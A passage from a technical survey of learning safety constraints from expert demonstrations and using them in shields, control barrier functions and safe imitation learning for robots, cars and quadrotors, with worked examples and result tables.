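The choice of constraint also affects how hard the test is. A robot that can stop almost immediately at x = −3 has a tube only slightly larger than the forbidden region, so the right constraint hardly changes with the dynamics. A heavy vehicle approaching an obstacle at speed would be a harder test. According to the survey, researchers have done little work on how learned constraints generalise to real control problems, and most test environments are simulated.

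### Estimating the dynamics instead

Training against an opponent prepares the policy for errors without identifying which error is present. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead estimates the expert's reward together with the dynamics that the expert believes in. For example, an expert who brakes early might strongly dislike walls or might believe that the brakes are weak.

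Behaviour alone often fits both explanations, so the method assumes in advance how accurate the expert's model of the environment is. The resulting policy was robust when the assumed accuracy was high. Assuming high accuracy is reasonable for a driver who knows the car well, but less so for someone steering an unfamiliar robot by keyboard. To apply the idea to constraints, a learner would have to work out whether the expert brakes early because of the reward, the constraint or their beliefs about the machine.

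Conditions can also change while the machine is running. Liu and colleagues point out that a fixed minimum distance between cars, inferred from old recordings, could be too cautious in some conditions and dangerously lax in others. A car travelling at 30 m/s needs about 56 m to stop on a dry road where it can brake at 8 m/s², but about 113 m on a wet road where it can brake at only 4 m/s². They suggest using neural networks designed for sequences to learn constraints that change over time, or updating the constraint as new observations arrive. However, if the only recordings come from dry days, the network has no examples of how the gap should change in the rain, and the car would still need a model of its brakes to calculate that change.

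## Can a constraint learned from demonstrations be used in a shield?

A shield needs a set of states from which the machine can stay safe indefinitely. ICRL usually returns only a network that estimates a cost for each state and action. The estimate is not guaranteed to be correct, and even a correct estimate does not show that the machine can keep avoiding the costly states.

### What the shield still needs

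Engineers can turn the estimated cost into a set of forbidden states by choosing a threshold and including every state whose cost exceeds it. As with any constraint, the shield also needs a model of the machine and a bound on the model's error.

A shield that uses a learned constraint also needs a margin for errors in the inference. Suppose the robot that brakes at 2 m/s² learns the position of the wall from demonstrations, and the inferred position is 0.2 m too far away. The shield would then let the robot hit the real wall at up to 0.89 m/s. Moving the inferred wall 0.2 m closer would prevent this, but engineers can only choose this margin if they know how large the error could be.

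Finally, every permitted state must have an action that leads to another permitted state. Suppose the inferred constraint allows 2 m/s at 1 m or more from the wall and 1 m/s between 0.25 m and 1 m, and forbids anything closer. The robot could stop in time from every permitted state, but at 2 m/s and 1 m from the wall, it cannot slow to 1 m/s immediately, so the shield cannot verify any action. With a model of the brakes, engineers can remove such states from the permitted set. If the robot can brake at any moment, it may then travel at 2 m/s only when at least 1.75 m from the wall.

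### Keeping every constraint that fits

Inverse optimisation starts from the KKT conditions, which the best solution to a constrained problem must satisfy. The constraint has a known form with unknown numbers θ, such as the position of a wall. It is written g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0, where ξ is a whole trajectory. Let F be the set of all values of θ for which the demonstrations satisfy the conditions. A trajectory counts as safe only if every value in F permits it:

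G_safe = { ξ : g(ξ, θ) ≤ 0 for every θ in F }

If the demonstrations are optimal, the true θ is in F, so the true constraint permits every trajectory in G_safe. For example, if an expert wants to drive 10 m but stops after 4 m, the wall must be at 4 m. If the expert's goal is at 3 m and it stops there, the wall could be anywhere beyond 3 m, so only trajectories that stay within 3 m are guaranteed to be safe.

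Zhang, Chiu and Chou (2025) prove this for several machines that have to avoid one another in *Constraint Learning in Multi-Agent Dynamic Games from Demonstrations of Local Nash Interactions*, building on a method for single machines by Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020). The demonstrations must be local Nash equilibria, meaning that no machine could do better by slightly changing its own trajectory while the others keep to theirs. The proof also requires the correct dynamics, each machine's correct objective and a form of constraint that includes the true one.

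Listing every value in F is often impractical. The method can instead take one candidate trajectory and find the nearest trajectory that some value in F forbids. Every trajectory closer to the candidate than that one is safe. If the robot with the goal at 3 m never goes beyond 2.5 m on the candidate trajectory, it can deviate by up to 0.5 m at any step.

In 100 simulated tests with different starts and goals, plans that used the inferred constraint never violated the true one. Plans from a method that inferred a penalty for closeness violated the true constraint in 36% of cases. The constraint method took about 99 ms per case, compared with 69 ms for the penalty method. Inferring the constraints among 100 machines with spherical safety zones took 6.2 s.

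However, the assumptions are hard to check. In one simulation, the method assumed box-shaped zones when the true zone was an ellipse. A union of three boxes approximated the ellipse reasonably well and satisfied the KKT conditions exactly, so a perfect fit doesn't show that the assumed form is right. In tests with real wheeled robots, the demonstrations were not exactly optimal, so the method chose the constraint that came closest to satisfying the conditions. The resulting plans were safe, but the proof does not cover this case, because the true constraint may not be the one that comes closest.

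Other inverse-optimisation methods guarantee less. *Constraint Inference in Control Tasks from Expert Demonstrations via Inverse Optimization* (Papadimitriou and Li, 2023) infers straight-line limits for machines with known linear dynamics. The method can recover the limits exactly if it is given the number of limits and the recorded states at which the expert touched each one. In a plane, for instance, two points of contact determine a straight wall. Without this information, the algorithm reduces the error in the KKT conditions step by step, and Papadimitriou and Li prove only that it converges to a stationary point, which may not be the true constraint. CF-KKT has no guarantee that everything its network permits is safe.

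Even the stronger guarantee covers only trajectories of a fixed length, so a trajectory could count as safe and end just before a crash. The robot arm's shield avoids this problem by checking trajectories that end in a standstill. The shield could use the set G_safe for a stationary obstacle if every trajectory the arm might follow, allowing for model error, lies in that set.

### Barrier functions from safe recordings

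Demonstrations can also supply the safe actions that a shield needs. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, train a barrier function h on recorded states and actions, with three requirements:

- At recorded states well inside the region that the expert visited, h is at least γ_safe.
- At sampled points in a thin layer around that region, h is at most −γ_unsafe.
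- At every recorded state, the expert's own action satisfies the barrier condition with a margin of γ_dyn to spare.

The last requirement ensures that a suitable action exists at each recorded state. To extend it to the states in between, Robey and colleagues use a limit on how fast the condition can change. If every state in the region is within a distance ε of a recorded one, and the value of the condition changes by at most L per unit of distance, then the condition holds throughout the region when

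ε ≤ γ_dyn / L

Similar limits apply to the other two margins. The proof also requires that the dynamics be known exactly and that every state within ε of a recorded one be safe. Demonstrations alone cannot establish the second condition, because an expert may have passed within ε of an unsafe state.

Robey and colleagues verified all the conditions for a simple system with two state variables. With ε = 0.0167 and γ_dyn = 0.01, the value of the condition could change by at most 0.6 per unit of distance. The demonstrations circled the origin, so the learned safe set was a ring with inner and outer radii of about 0.23 and 0.40, although the true constraint only required both variables to be at most 1. The hole in the middle does not need to be forbidden, since the system cannot leave it without crossing the ring.

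Recordings this dense are feasible only for systems with few state variables. Covering a region 60 times as wide as ε takes on the order of 3,600 points with two state variables, but about 2 × 10²¹ for a six-joint arm, which has twelve. Robey and colleagues point out that experts usually stay in a much smaller region, which considerably reduces the number of points needed.

Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, no longer require perfect dynamics or measurements. They subtract two terms from the barrier condition, one for the largest possible error in the dynamics model and one for the largest possible error in the estimated state. The learned barrier function is valid if the recordings are dense enough and the condition still holds after both subtractions.

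Lindemann and colleagues applied the method to keeping a simulated car in its lane, including with camera images. To create unsafe examples, they labelled roughly the outermost 40% of the recorded safe states as unsafe, which makes the learned set smaller. The conditions are still hard to verify, because computing exactly how fast a neural network's output can change is intractable in general, and simple bounds are loose. They acknowledge that satisfying all the conditions may be impossible in practice.

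### An inferred constraint inside a filter

Robey and colleagues treat everything outside the recorded region as unsafe, even places the expert had no reason to visit. *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* instead compares the expert with a reference controller that performs the task without regard for safety.

The method follows the usual ICRL loop, but it filters the controller instead of training a policy. In each round, it labels simulated states as safe or unsafe under the current constraint, trains a neural barrier function on these labels, and corrects the controller's actions by projection.

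The table shows how often four simulated machines collided or entered another forbidden state. "True labels" means that the barrier function was learned from correct safety labels, and "boundary labels" refers to a version of Lindemann and colleagues' method.

| Task | Inferred labels | True labels | Boundary labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point-shaped robot | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Pendulum | 0.2% | 0.6% | 5.0% |
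| Car at constant speed | 1.8% | 0.3% | 69.3% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% | 1.5% | 75.0% |

With boundary labels, the point-shaped robot was safe mainly because it was overly cautious, and it reached its goal in only 10% of runs, compared with 81% with inferred labels. Lindemann and colleagues' theorem applies only when its conditions hold, so the high collision rates in the last column do not contradict it.

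On the quadrotor, inferred labels led to far more collisions than true labels, so most of the failures probably came from errors in the inferred constraint. To save time, these runs used a coarse search over actions instead of the barrier function until the last round of training. Training the barrier function in every round reduced the quadrotor's collision rate to 9.3%, which is still far too high for a hard constraint.

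The results also depended heavily on the threshold that separates safe from unsafe costs. The best threshold ranged from 0.3 to 0.6 across the four tasks, and engineers need some validation data with known outcomes to find it.

### Training towards projected actions

Engineers want the policy to need the filter less, wherever the filter's constraint came from. *Interleaved Projected Gradient Descent for Safe Imitation Learning* (2026) trains a network to copy an expert while respecting a known constraint. This reverses the problem in ICRL, which learns the constraint from the expert's behaviour.

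The usual approach adds a penalty to the imitation loss, proportional to the squared size of the correction. The learned action is then a compromise between the expert's action and the corrected one, and it can remain outside the safe set. If the expert's action is +1.5 and the highest safe acceleration is 0, a penalty with weight λ gives an action of 1.5/(1 + λ). This is about 0.14 for λ = 10 and stays above 0 for any finite λ.

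The interleaved method trains for imitation and safety in separate steps. It takes one step towards the expert's actions, then several towards the projections of the network's own actions onto the safe set. For example, the imitation step might move the action from 0 to 0.15. If each safety step halves the excess, three steps reduce it to about 0.02 and six to about 0.002. The number of safety steps grows slowly during training, which in the idealised analysis brings the network's actions into the safe set on all training states.

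The main experiment used a simulated racing car on an L-shaped track. The network gradually took over the driving during training, while the expert supplied the action it would have taken in each state. The given filter accepted an action only if the car could then brake and steer back to the centre line without leaving the track. An episode counted as a violation if the car left the track limits or turned more than 90° away from the track's direction. None of the trained networks had a filter in the final test.

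| Controller | Episodes with a violation | Lap time |
|---|---|---|
| Expert | 25.8% | 5.171 s |
| Expert with filter | 0% | 5.219 s |
| Plain imitation | 15.3% | 5.144 s |
| Imitation of the filtered expert | 6.7% | 5.189 s |
| Imitation with penalty, best weight | 5.8% | 5.136 s |
| Interleaved training | 1.0% | 5.139 s |

Interleaved training was therefore much safer than plain imitation and no slower. The 1.0% violation rate comes from 7 violations in 720 episodes across six training runs, four of which had none. This low rate depended on large enough safety steps, as about 13% of episodes still had violations when the weight on these steps was 1 or below. It also depended on recomputing the projections before every safety step, and holding them fixed raised the rate to 6.1%.

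The theory does not explain these results, because its conditions fail in racing. The filter corrected the action in only 6% to 7.5% of the states used for the safety steps, and 88% to 95% of the change these steps made to the network's actions was in states that needed no correction. The improvement seems to have come from the data. A new network trained by plain imitation on data from an interleaved run had violations in 3.6% of episodes, compared with 31% for one trained on data from a plain run. The safety steps had apparently led the car into states where the expert's advice was safer.

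The paper still recommends a filter as a fallback, since its guarantees cover only the training states.

### Inference, verification and training together

None of these studies does all three of inferring a constraint, verifying a safe set for it and training a policy behind the resulting shield. The neural barrier method comes closest to a complete system, but does not verify its barrier function or train its reference controller. The 2025 method of Zhang and colleagues links inference to proof most strongly, but uses the result to plan trajectories. The racing study trains its network with a filter, but someone has to supply the constraint. Research on such combinations continues, for example in *Discriminative Barrier Functions for Safe Adversarial Imitation Learning from Observation* (2026).

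The most direct way to combine these methods would be to infer G_safe by inverse optimisation, use it in a shield that checks complete stopping trajectories, and train the policy with that shield in place. This would suit constraints with a simple known form, such as a safety zone whose size must be learned, but would suit unwritten driving rules less well because nobody knows their form or exactly what drivers are trying to achieve.

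If a shield used a learned constraint, its hard guarantee would depend on assumptions about the expert as well as the machine. Engineers can test a model of the brakes by braking, but a wrong assumption about the expert's aims is harder to detect because the resulting constraint may still fit the demonstrations perfectly. The shield would then enforce the wrong constraint without any sign of error.
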